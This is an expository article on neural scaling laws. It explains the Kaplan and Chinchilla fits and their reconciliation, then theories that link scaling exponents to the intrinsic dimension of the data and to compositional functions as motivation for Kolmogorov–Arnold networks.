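# Neural scaling laws and whether low-dimensional function representations make networks scale faster

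## What a neural scaling law measures

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it: the number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation. Over a wide range, the error that more scale can remove falls as a power of the resource, so each doubling of the resource reduces that error by the same fraction. The power is called the scaling exponent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) are the two founding papers on scaling laws for language models.

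Developers rely on such formulas to avoid having to train a very large model more than once. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from a formula fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The exponents for language are small, though, so lowering the loss takes large increases in scale. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) say they study the question partly because understanding what determines the exponents might show how far they can be raised. One line of theory traces the exponent to low-dimensional structure in the function that the network has to learn. Proponents of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), whose connections are learned functions of one variable, conclude from this that a network that represents such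 structure directly should scale faster than a standard one.

### Networks, loss and compute

The standard kind of neural network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It alternates linear maps, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, with a nonlinear function that acts on each sum separately. Training changes the weights but not the nonlinear function.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has an attention step, in which every position gathers information from earlier positions, and an MLP, which then processes each position separately. In the standard proportions that Kaplan and colleagues tabulate, the MLPs hold two-thirds of all parameters outside the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. A better replacement for the MLP would therefore affect most of a language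 model.

Training lowers a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Language models use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens in a text. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

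Scale has three measures: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. N and D nearly determine C. When the model turns text into predictions (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND. This estimate leaves out a part of the attention step that grows with the length of the text, which is small when the network is wide enough. For six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

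### The form of the law

In terms of compute, the law reads

L = E + A·C^(−γ)

Here L is the loss and E is the irreducible loss, the part that scaling cannot remove. Text has irreducible loss because the preceding words often don't determine what comes next. The clearest example is the first token of a document, where a model can do no better than assign each token its overall frequency. The reducible loss is L − E, A is the scaling constant, and γ is the scaling exponent.

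The second form separates parameters from data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The A in this formula differs from the A above. The A term is the extra loss from having only N parameters to represent the ideal predictor. The B term is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

For a fixed compute budget the product ND cannot change, so a larger model has to see less text. The split that gives the lowest loss is the compute-optimal one, and it is the losses along this best split that the formula in C describes. At the best split, a small shift of compute from data to parameters gains exactly as much as it loses. That condition makes αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β, which means that both terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. Solving it together with C = 6ND gives N growing as C^(β/(α+β)) and a compute exponent of

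γ = αβ/(α+β), or equivalently 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β

### The first two measurements

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding embeddings, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied depth, width, context length and batch size. At a fixed parameter count, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. They fitted a separate power law to each measure of scale, without an irreducible term, and found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters thus multiplies the loss by 0.95. They knew that a language model's loss must flatten out somewhere above zero but saw no sign of this in the range they tested. They advised spending most of any new compute on larger models, with the best parameter count N growing with compute C as C^0.73.

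Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended a different split. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. In all three estimates, parameters and tokens grow at roughly the same rate. One of them, a direct fit of the two-variable formula, gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute DeepMind had earlier used for Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

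Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found an error in that fit. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper, and the published formula did not match them. The DeepMind team later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published numbers made the mismatch worse. The corrected exponents are close to each other, each with a standard error of about 0.02. The corrected formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, whereas the faulty one implied about 70.

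| Fit | Irreducible loss | Exponent in parameters | Exponent in data | Exponent in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | left out | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.178 |

The conflict over how to split compute arose mostly from different ways of counting parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trained five tiny models and analysed them with and without embedding parameters. The best N grew as C^0.49 when they counted embeddings and as C^0.74 when they didn't. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's, so leaving them out bends the curve at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues studied. The loss exponents, 0.050 against 0.155 or more, differ largely because Kaplan and colleagues'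 fit had no irreducible term.

### Slope and shift

Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line:

log(L − E) = log A − γ·log C

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the constant A sets the height of the line and the exponent γ sets its slope. Improving A moves the whole line down without changing its slope, whereas improving γ makes the line steeper, so the gap between the old line and the new one widens for as long as the law holds.

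Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying the scale by 2^(1/γ). The two Chinchilla estimates of the exponent γ for compute, 0.155 and 0.178, give factors of about 88 and 49. An exponent of 1/6, which lies between them, gives 64. An exponent of 4, which proponents of KANs have claimed, gives about 1.19. A tenfold reduction in this loss would take a million times the scale at an exponent of 1/6 and less than twice the scale at 4.

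The constant A also matters. When the exponent is 1/6, halving A has the same effect as using 64 times the compute, at every scale.

### The compute multiplier

Researchers often express the advantage of one architecture over another as a compute multiplier: how many times more compute the baseline needs to reach the same loss. It follows from the law in a few lines. Let architecture A be the baseline and B the variant, with the same irreducible loss, constants k_A and k_B, and exponents γ_A and γ_B. With compute C, the baseline reaches a reducible loss of k_A·C^(−γ_A). The variant reaches the same value at the compute C_B that satisfies

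k_B·C_B^(−γ_B) = k_A·C^(−γ_A)

Solving for C_B and dividing C by it gives the multiplier:

C/C_B = (k_A/k_B)^(1/γ_B) · C^(1 − γ_A/γ_B)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every budget. If the variant has the better exponent, the multiplier grows without limit, though perhaps slowly. With γ_A = 0.16 and γ_B = 0.17, it roughly doubles each time compute grows by a factor of 100,000.

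Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) measured both patterns in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. For a deeper version of their standard transformer, the multiplier stayed at about 1.08 between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. Another variant normalises the signal between blocks of layers and adds new layers partway through training. Its multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over the same range, which by the formula above corresponds to an exponent only about 4 per cent higher. On a second dataset, they measured a multiplier of 1.6 for this variant at 10^20 operations and projected 2.7 at 10^25, which is nearly four orders of magnitude more compute than they used for their largest model.

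A variant with a better exponent can also have a worse constant, in which case its loss is higher at small budgets. In the example with exponents 0.16 and 0.17, if the variant's reducible loss is 5 per cent higher at some starting budget, it would need about 130 times that budget to match the baseline. A comparison at one scale therefore cannot separate the effect of the constant from that of the exponent.

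The derivation also assumes that A and B have the same irreducible loss. This is a natural assumption for two architectures that predict the same text, because irreducible loss comes from the unpredictability of the text. If B had a lower irreducible loss than A, B could reach some losses that A could not reach with any amount of compute, and the multiplier would have no finite value at those losses.

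### Which error, and which resource

A scaling exponent depends on how the error is measured. When a network predicts numbers instead of tokens, the usual loss is the mean squared error (MSE), but some papers report its square root (RMSE), which has the same unit as the predicted quantity. If the RMSE falls as N^(−p), the MSE falls as N^(−2p), so an exponent of 4 for RMSE is an exponent of 8 for MSE. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) gives an exponent of about 4/d for the squared error of a piecewise-linear fit in d dimensions, which is 2/d for RMSE. Cross-entropy scales like MSE because, close to the right answer, its excess over the minimum grows with the square of the error in the predicted probabilities.

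Exponents for different resources are not directly comparable either. For the same models, the corrected Chinchilla fit has exponents of α = 0.35 in parameters, β = 0.37 in data and γ = 0.178 in compute. Extra compute must be split between more parameters and more data, so 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, and γ is always smaller than both α and β. A larger parameter exponent therefore improves compute scaling only up to a limit set by the data exponent. If α rose to 4 while β stayed at 0.37, γ would rise only to about 0.34.

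Papers can use the word "data" for different measurements. For their data exponent, Kaplan and colleagues trained a large model repeatedly on a limited set of text until the test loss stopped falling. Hoffmann and colleagues counted tokens that a model saw roughly once, in runs that ended well before the model had finished improving. Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent, 0.095, also does not enter their own formula for compute, which combines exponents for model size, batch size and number of training steps. This helps explain why they advised putting most new compute into parameters even though their data exponent is larger than their parameter exponent, a puzzle in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

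### Errors in the irreducible loss

Nobody observes E. It comes out of the same fit as the exponent, and a mistake in one spoils the other. Suppose that the true floor is E and the analyst assumes E′. The slope on logarithmic axes, at loss L, is then

γ·(L − E)/(L − E′)

For models with a loss near 2.6, and with the corrected Chinchilla values of E = 1.82 and γ = 0.178, an analyst who leaves out the floor (E′ = 0) gets an exponent of 0.053, while one who sets it too high, at 2.0, gets 0.23. The first figure is close to the 0.050 of Kaplan and colleagues, though the comparison is only illustrative because the two teams used different text and tokens. Nearly all studies that fit compute without a floor also report an exponent of about 0.05, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. Pearce and Song confirmed the diagnosis by simulation.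 They generated training curves from the Chinchilla formula for models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, left out the embeddings and the floor, and recovered exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. The matching value from Kaplan and colleagues, before adjusting for batch size, is 0.057.

Barkeshli and colleagues also found this effect in real models when they refitted six language models from the public Pythia series. Leaving out the irreducible loss changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and increased the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They conclude that the raw loss of a language model should curve on logarithmic axes, so a clean straight line through it doesn't prove that the fit is good.

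A fit that includes E may not determine it precisely. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, fitted 136 points spread over ten compute budgets but could establish only that E was below about 0.2. Raising E and the exponent for parameters together fitted the data about as well, so the exponent could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.29. This uncertainty affects comparisons between architectures less. Chen and colleagues fit E once, on the standard transformer, and use it for every variant. By the formula above, an error in that shared value multiplies all the exponents by the same factor at any given loss, so their ratios don't change.

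The power law is an approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their compute-optimal frontier curved slightly as models grew. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, because different ranges can have different slopes. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponent varied between about 0.3 and 0.6. A small general-purpose neural network also predicted losses outside its fitting data with almost half the squared error of the two-variable formula. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that the formula stops being useful at very large budgets, because the loss is so close to E that every sensible split of the compute does equally well.

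### The curse of dimensionality

A classical explanation for exponents this small is the curse of dimensionality, which means that the resources needed to reach a fixed accuracy grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Suppose a function is learned by dividing its input space into cells and storing one value for each. With ten intervals along each axis, a function of one input needs 10 cells, a function of two needs 100, and a function of ten needs 10 billion.

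Bahri and colleagues make the same point in terms of scaling. Halving the width of every region in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many regions, and so 2^d times the parameters or data. If the error shrinks in proportion to the width, it falls as N^(−1/d). Six dimensions would therefore produce an exponent of 1/6, and halving the error would take 2^6, or 64, times the parameters or data. Smoother functions and better fits raise the numerator of the exponent, as in the 4/d above, but the denominator is still d.

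If this held in practice, most of machine learning would be impossible. A small greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 input numbers, and at an exponent of 4/1,024, halving the squared error would take 2^256 times the data. Networks do much better than that on images. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of two decades of work on data with very many variables, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue that dimension by itself is rarely the fundamental obstacle. They argue that structure makes such problems tractable by keeping the real complexity low, for example when only a few of the variables matter.

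## How the dimension of the data could set the exponent

Data rarely fill the space that their coordinates span. Suppose someone takes 32-by-32-pixel greyscale photographs of an object on a turntable. Each photograph is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, but the photographs differ only in the angle of the turntable, so the points lie along a curve. If the camera also moved up and down, they would lie on a two-dimensional surface. Such a curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions, is a manifold. The intrinsic dimension of the data, d, is the number of independent directions in which they vary, which is one for the curve and two for the surface. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argued that the scaling exponent depends on d and not on the number of coordinates. That would explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

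### From regions to an exponent

The argument starts as ordinary curve fitting, with the same division into cells that produces the curse of dimensionality. The target is a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the model fits a simple function in each small cube of width w. With a fixed number of parameters per small cube, N is proportional to w^(−d), and so

w ∝ N^(−1/d)

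The error inside a region depends on what the model fits there. A constant can match the target at one point. Elsewhere in the region, the error is at most the target's steepest slope times the distance from that point, so it is proportional to w. A linear function can match the target's slope as well. Only the curvature is left over, and it causes an error proportional to w². Squaring this gives

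MSE ∝ (w²)² = w⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

With constant pieces, the loss falls only as N^(−2/d). In general, if the pieces are polynomials of degree k and the loss is the p-th power of the error, the loss falls as N^(−(k+1)p/d).

Sharma and Kaplan chose the linear case because a network built from ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces. The ReLU is a common nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network can have far more pieces than parameters, but it cannot adjust them independently, so Sharma and Kaplan expect N to determine the number of useful pieces. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent, 4/d, for the reducible loss.

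The step from curve fitting to real networks is a conjecture, as Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge. It assumes that a trained network finds the data manifold and spends its parameters on dividing up the manifold instead of the empty space around it. If so, the cost of scaling depends steeply on d:

| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent 4/d | Growth in parameters to halve the loss | Growth in parameters for a tenfold fall in loss |
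|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 100 | 0.04 | about 34 million times | 10^25 times |

The same reasoning may explain why power laws can hold over such long ranges. At d = 20, halving the width of the regions takes about a million times as many parameters. A network can therefore grow by many orders of magnitude while its resolution changes only slightly.

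The calculation gives only an upper limit on the error, so the exponent should be at least 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan expect it to equal 4/d for a target with no special structure and to be larger for simpler targets.

### Measuring intrinsic dimension

Testing the theory requires a value of d that doesn't come from the exponent itself. The usual methods use distances between neighbouring points. The two-nearest-neighbours method divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points are about equally dense throughout a small neighbourhood, the share of points with a ratio above μ is μ^(−d), so the method estimates d from how quickly this share falls as μ increases. A related method, maximum-likelihood estimation, uses the distances to more neighbours, such as 20 or 100.

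High dimensions are hard to measure this way. By the formula above, the median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100, so in high dimensions a slight distortion of the distances can change the estimate a lot. Sharma and Kaplan tried both methods on artificial data with known dimensions between 2 and 128. They found the two-neighbour method fairly reliable up to about 20 dimensions. Beyond that, its estimates were usually too low.

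They applied the methods to a trained network's activations (the numbers it computes internally), mostly those of the last layer before the output. Raw inputs would be unsuitable because the relevant dimension depends on the task. A network that classifies photographs, for instance, can ignore any variation that doesn't help it tell the classes apart.

### Tests on artificial tasks and images

The cleanest test trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with fixed random weights. The experimenter can choose how many inputs the teacher uses and generate as much data as the student needs. Sharma and Kaplan used teachers with 2 to 19 inputs and trained students of many sizes on each. With both MSE and cross-entropy loss, 4/α was almost equal to the measured intrinsic dimension, where α is the scaling exponent for parameter count.

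The agreement was looser when they replaced the measured dimension with the number of inputs, which was about 5.5/α rather than 4/α. They suspected that random teachers are often too simple to make full use of their inputs. When they generated 5,000 teachers and kept the least linear one, the factor fell from 5.5 to 4.6. They also checked where the 4 comes from by changing the power p in the loss. At a dimension of about 7, the exponent followed 2p/d, as the derivation requires.

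For images, they trained small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The networks had about 5,400 to 70,000 parameters, and 4/α again matched d well. The evidence is less clean than with teachers, because even the smallest network did better on its training images than on new ones, so a shortage of data affected the measured exponent. The power laws on three other image collections were less clear. For larger networks on CIFAR-10, other teams had published an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8, which also fits 4/d, but that exponent describes the share of misclassified images, not the loss.

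### The first test on language

For language, Sharma and Kaplan took the parameter exponent α = 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues, which makes 4/α about 53. They ran the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 10,000 texts and estimated a dimension of at least 90 from the final-layer activations at the last token of each text.

This is consistent with the theory, because 0.076 is above the minimum of 4/90, or 0.044. But the test is weak, because any exponent above 0.044 would have passed and the estimator is unreliable at such high dimensions. Activations from the first attention layer gave estimates of 50 to 80, which is close to 53. Sharma and Kaplan did not count this as support, since only the final layer isolates what the model uses to predict a single token.

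The value of 53 is doubtful because the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit without an irreducible loss. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, 4/α is only 11. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) assumes an exponent of 2/d instead and gets a dimension of about 5.7 from the Chinchilla results. The same formula gives a dimension of 26 for Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. The paper attributes the difference to under-training of Kaplan and colleagues' large models, though much of it arises because their fit omits the irreducible loss. Depending on the fit and the formula, published exponents for language imply a dimension from below 6 to above 50.

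### Scarce resources and plentiful ones

Sharma and Kaplan dealt with parameters and assumed unlimited data. Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to data and distinguished two regimes.

In the resolution-limited regime, one resource is practically unlimited and the loss depends on the other. When a very large network is trained on D examples, its error on a new input depends on the distance to the nearest training example, which shrinks as D^(−1/d). This distance plays the same role as the width of a region, so the data exponent should also be about 4/d. Bahri and colleagues prove a weaker bound. The loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d) if the network fits every training example exactly and the network, target and loss all have bounded slopes. The factor of 4 comes from a further argument about typical smooth functions.

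In the variance-limited regime, the scarce resource stays fixed while the plentiful one grows. For example, when a small network has far more data than it needs, its loss approaches a floor that depends on its size. The remaining gap comes from chance differences between training samples, and this variance falls as 1/D, where D is the size of the dataset. The exponent is therefore 1, whatever the data or architecture. The gap also shrinks as 1/width when an already very wide network gets wider on a fixed dataset. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 for both cases on several image collections. Because these exponents don't depend on the data's dimension, they can't be used to estimate it. Developers train real networks closer to the resolution-limited regime, where exponents usually lie between 0 and 1.

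Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 4/d for both data and parameters when they trained networks to imitate teacher networks with two to nine inputs. On real image datasets, they describe the relationship as "less clear". The close agreement with 4/d therefore comes mainly from tasks where the experimenters built the target themselves.

Bahri and colleagues also tested how the images and their labels each affect the exponent. They merged the 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100 into broader categories and measured how performance improved with more data. The loss depended on the number of categories, but the data exponent did not visibly change. Adding random noise to the images in CIFAR-10, however, strongly affected the exponent. They suggest that networks learn the manifold of the images largely independently of the classification task.

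This is good evidence that the exponent depends on the inputs. It fits less well with Sharma and Kaplan's view that the manifold contains only the features the task requires. On that view, coarser labels might have lowered the dimension and raised the exponent.

### What the theorems for transformers establish

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, gave proofs for transformers. They assume that the inputs lie on a smooth, bounded manifold of dimension d that never comes arbitrarily close to touching itself. They also assume that the target function f satisfies

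|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ H·|x − y|^h, with 0 < h ≤ 1

Here H is a constant and h measures smoothness. At h = 1 the function has a bounded slope, and smaller values of h allow more abrupt changes.

Their approximation theorem shows that, for any error tolerance, some transformer approximates the function within that tolerance everywhere on the manifold, with a squared error that falls as N^(−2h/d). The proof constructs the transformer by covering the manifold with overlapping patches, flattening each patch into d coordinates, approximating the function there and adding up the results. The number of layers depends only on the logarithm of d. Greater accuracy comes from adding hidden tokens and attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run in parallel.

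Their statistical theorem concerns learning from D examples. A larger network can approximate the target better, but it has more parameters to estimate from the same data. The total squared error therefore behaves like

N^(−2h/d) + N/D

The two terms balance when N grows as D^(d/(2h+d)), which makes the error fall as D^(−2h/(2h+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. The number of input coordinates multiplies the bound but does not affect the exponent.

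For h = 1, the predicted exponents are 2/d in parameters and 2/(2+d) in data. The first is half of Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d because a bounded slope only justifies approximating the function with constant pieces. Both theorems concern the best transformer of a given size, and neither shows that training finds it. They also concern fitting a continuous function, which is not quite the same as next-token prediction.

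### How well the predictions match language models

Havrilla and Liao tested the data exponent by training 125-million-parameter models on three datasets: web text, SQL database code, and TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models. They varied the amount of data by a factor of 1,000 and estimated the dimension by maximum likelihood from final-layer activations. The observed exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them, usually too high. TinyStories had the lowest estimated dimension and the largest exponent.

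An error of 0.02 is less impressive than it sounds because the formula is not very sensitive to d in this range. For an observed exponent of 0.11, any dimension between about 13 and 20 gives a prediction within 0.02. Nearly all of Havrilla and Liao's estimates for text fall in that interval. The formula also orders TinyStories correctly relative to the other two collections, which is perhaps better evidence than the size of the errors.

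The predictions for model size were less accurate. For web text, the estimated dimension was 15.6 to 18.7, depending on the model that produced the activations. 2/d is therefore about 0.11 to 0.13, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076. Havrilla and Liao suggest that under-training of the largest models and the inherent unpredictability of text may explain the gap.

Their formulas also imply a relation between the two exponents that doesn't require any estimate of d:

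data exponent = parameter exponent / (1 + parameter exponent)

The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the parameter exponent. In the original Chinchilla fit, the parameter exponent of 0.34 predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to the fitted value of 0.28. In the corrected fit, the parameter exponent of 0.35 predicts 0.26, but the data exponent is 0.37, several standard errors higher. The data exponent is also the larger one in Kaplan and colleagues' results. Sharma and Kaplan had already noted that this is the usual pattern and that it conflicts with classical statistics. The theorems only limit how slowly the error can fall, so a faster rate doesn't refute them, but it does mean that they don't explain the measured values.

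Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) state in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory quantitatively predicts the exponents of modern language models. They instead derive data exponents from token statistics. Their prediction for TinyStories, 0.185, is consistent with their own training runs but is above the range that Havrilla and Liao measured. Havrilla and Liao's formula would give 0.185 only if the dimension of TinyStories were about 9.

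### Unstable dimensions and discrete text

Estimates of d for language differ by far more than the theory allows. Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 for a model with 117 million parameters, whereas Havrilla and Liao found about 13 to 20, mostly with models of similar size. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15 to 22 for models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At least part of the gap probably comes from which estimator was used and how the tokens were chosen. When Sharma and Kaplan took all 1,024 tokens from a single passage, instead of one token from each of many texts, they got a dimension of about 7.

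Estimates from a single method vary less. Havrilla and Liao's estimate for a large mixed collection of text rose only from 15.6 to 20.0 as the model grew from 410 million to 12.8 billion parameters. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and text may not have a single dimension. Sharma and Kaplan raise the possibility that the data lie on a manifold shaped like a pancake, with some directions so thin that only very large models can resolve them. The effective dimension would then rise with scale, and the exponent would fall.

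Text also lacks the small steps that the derivation relies on. A turntable can turn by half a degree, but no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Researchers therefore measure the dimension of the network's activations, which are continuous, but that dimension depends on the network as well as the text.

The function that a language model learns may also be far from smooth, because adding one word, such as "not", can change what is likely to come next. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue by analogy with turbulent fluids that rough data lower the exponent from 4/d to 4h/d, where h measures smoothness. In turbulence h is about 1/3, which has the same effect as tripling the dimension. They offer no new test on language. If h is adjustable, a wrong dimension can still match the data, because the parameter exponent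 fixes only the ratio h/d. Havrilla and Liao set h = 1 throughout and say that a better estimate would probably improve their predictions.

### What this leaves for the architecture

The derivation does not depend on how a network arranges its parameters. If two architectures both fit linear pieces and find the same manifold, they should have the same exponent and differ only in the scaling constant. Sharma and Kaplan explicitly predict this. They cite Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The losses of the two differed only by a constant factor over a large range of sizes. Sharma and Kaplan did not measure both exponents and dimensions across different architectures.

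*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) extends the theory to transformers in which each MLP layer consists of many separate MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. It derives the same exponents as Havrilla and Liao, provided that N counts only the parameters active for each token. Choosing between experts adds a term to the error bound that can change the constant but not the exponent. These are worst-case bounds, so real models could do better. Bahri and colleagues did find one effect of architecture in image networks, where the data exponent rose with width up to a certain point.

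Under the theory, an architecture could still achieve a better exponent. It could represent the same data in fewer dimensions, fit curved pieces to a target smooth enough to benefit from them, or take advantage of a target that is simpler than its number of inputs suggests.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this last possibility by adding up the outputs of three teachers, each with its own three inputs. The combined task had nine inputs and a measured dimension of about 9, but 4/α was only about 3. By the formula, cutting the loss tenfold takes 5.6 times as many parameters when 4/α is 3, compared with 178 times as many when it is 9. When they added a teacher with three inputs to one with six, the exponent matched that of the six-input teacher alone. The students were ordinary MLPs whose design did not build in the fact that the target was a sum.

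## Functions built from parts with few inputs

In Sharma and Kaplan's experiment with three teachers, loss on a target with nine independent inputs scaled like loss on a target with three, because the nine-input target was a sum of parts with three inputs each. A function can therefore be low-dimensional even when its data are not. Such a sum is a special case of a compositional function, which chains together simpler functions called components. Each component takes only a few values, which can be inputs or the results of earlier components. The number of values a component takes is its arity.

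### An example with four inputs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, the paper that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, give this example:

f = exp(sin(x1² + x2²) + sin(x3² + x4²))

If the four inputs vary independently, the data fill a four-dimensional space and their intrinsic dimension is 4. But nobody computing f has to handle four numbers at once. The computation is a tree with the inputs at the bottom:

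- Square each of the four inputs.
- Add x1² to x2², and x3² to x4².
- Take the sine of each sum.
- Add the two sines.
- Take the exponential of the result.

The three additions take two values each, and the other seven steps take one. The largest arity is therefore 2.

Some of these steps can be merged. The function then has three components: a = sin(x1² + x2²), b = sin(x3² + x4²), and exp(a + b). They form a binary tree with four inputs. A binary tree with d inputs has d − 1 components, because each component reduces the number of values by one, and the tree goes from d values to one.

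### The theorem for binary trees

Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016) worked out in *Learning Functions* how large a network has to be to approximate such a function. They measure size by the number of units, each of which is a weighted sum followed by the nonlinear function. The error ε is the largest error over the input space. Smoothness n means that each component has continuous, bounded derivatives up to order n.

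A general function of d inputs with this smoothness takes a shallow network, which has a single hidden layer, on the order of ε^(−d/n) units. If the function is a binary tree and the connections of a deep network match that tree, the number is on the order of

(d − 1)·ε^(−2/n)

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) state the result in this form in *Why and When Can Deep*. Ignoring constant factors, for eight inputs, n = 2 and an error of 0.01, the shallow network needs 100 million units and the deep one needs 700. With sixteen inputs, the shallow network needs 10^16 units and the deep one needs 1,500.

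The proof is short. Every component is a function of two inputs, so the shallow-network result with d = 2 applies to it: a group of M units can approximate it with an error of about M^(−n/2). Now consider a component h that receives the results of two others, h₁ and h₂, and replace all three by approximations P, P₁ and P₂, each with an error of at most ε. Then

|h(h₁, h₂) − P(P₁, P₂)| ≤ |h(h₁, h₂) − h(P₁, P₂)| + |h(P₁, P₂) − P(P₁, P₂)|

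The term before the plus sign is the error from feeding h slightly wrong inputs, which is at most proportional to ε because h has a bounded slope. The term after the plus sign is the error of P itself, which is at most ε. The total is therefore at most proportional to ε, and the same argument works at every level up the tree. Multiplying the number of units per component by the number of components, d − 1, gives the formula.

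This is why the input dimension disappears from the exponent. Extra inputs add components, but each new component is still a two-input problem. Solving the formula for the error gives

ε ∝ ((d − 1)/N)^(n/2)

where N is the number of units. On logarithmic axes, d shifts the line and has no effect on its slope.

The shift can be larger than the factor d − 1 suggests, because errors can grow as they pass up the tree. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, bounds the error of a chain of L functions by L·K^(L−1)·ε, where K is the steepest slope among the functions. With ten levels, the bound is 10ε if K is 1 and 5,120ε if K is 2. The 2016 theorem avoids this growth by assuming that no component has a slope above 1. *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) derives a similar effect for data, where deeper trees need more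 examples mainly because such amplification factors multiply from level to level.

The comparison with shallow networks is also weaker than it looks. The rate ε^(−d/n) is the best possible for the class of all functions with n derivatives, which means only that some function in the class is that hard to approximate. Mhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that this function might be pathological. Researchers have proved that shallow networks need exponentially many units for some compositional functions, such as certain rapidly oscillating ones, but they have not proved this for compositional functions in general.

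### Other graphs and arities

Because few formulas are binary trees, Poggio and colleagues extended the theorem to graphs in which components can have different numbers of inputs and one result can feed several later components. *Function approximation by deep networks* (Mhaskar and Poggio, 2019) developed this case further. A component with d_v inputs and smoothness n_v needs on the order of ε^(−d_v/n_v) units, and the network needs the sum of these. As ε shrinks, the component with the largest d_v/n_v dominates the sum and sets the exponent. A rough component with one input can therefore need more units than a very smooth one with three.

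The function |x² − y²| shows how decomposition can reduce the number of units a network needs. Approximating a general function of two inputs with a bounded slope to within error ε takes about ε^(−2) units. But x² − y² is a polynomial, which a fixed number of units can approximate as closely as desired. The remaining part, the absolute value, has only one input, so the whole function takes about ε^(−1) units.

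The network only needs to contain the function's graph, not match it exactly. A sufficiently large MLP contains it, since training could in principle set the unnecessary weights to zero. Those weights still count as parameters, and their number between two layers grows as the product of the widths.

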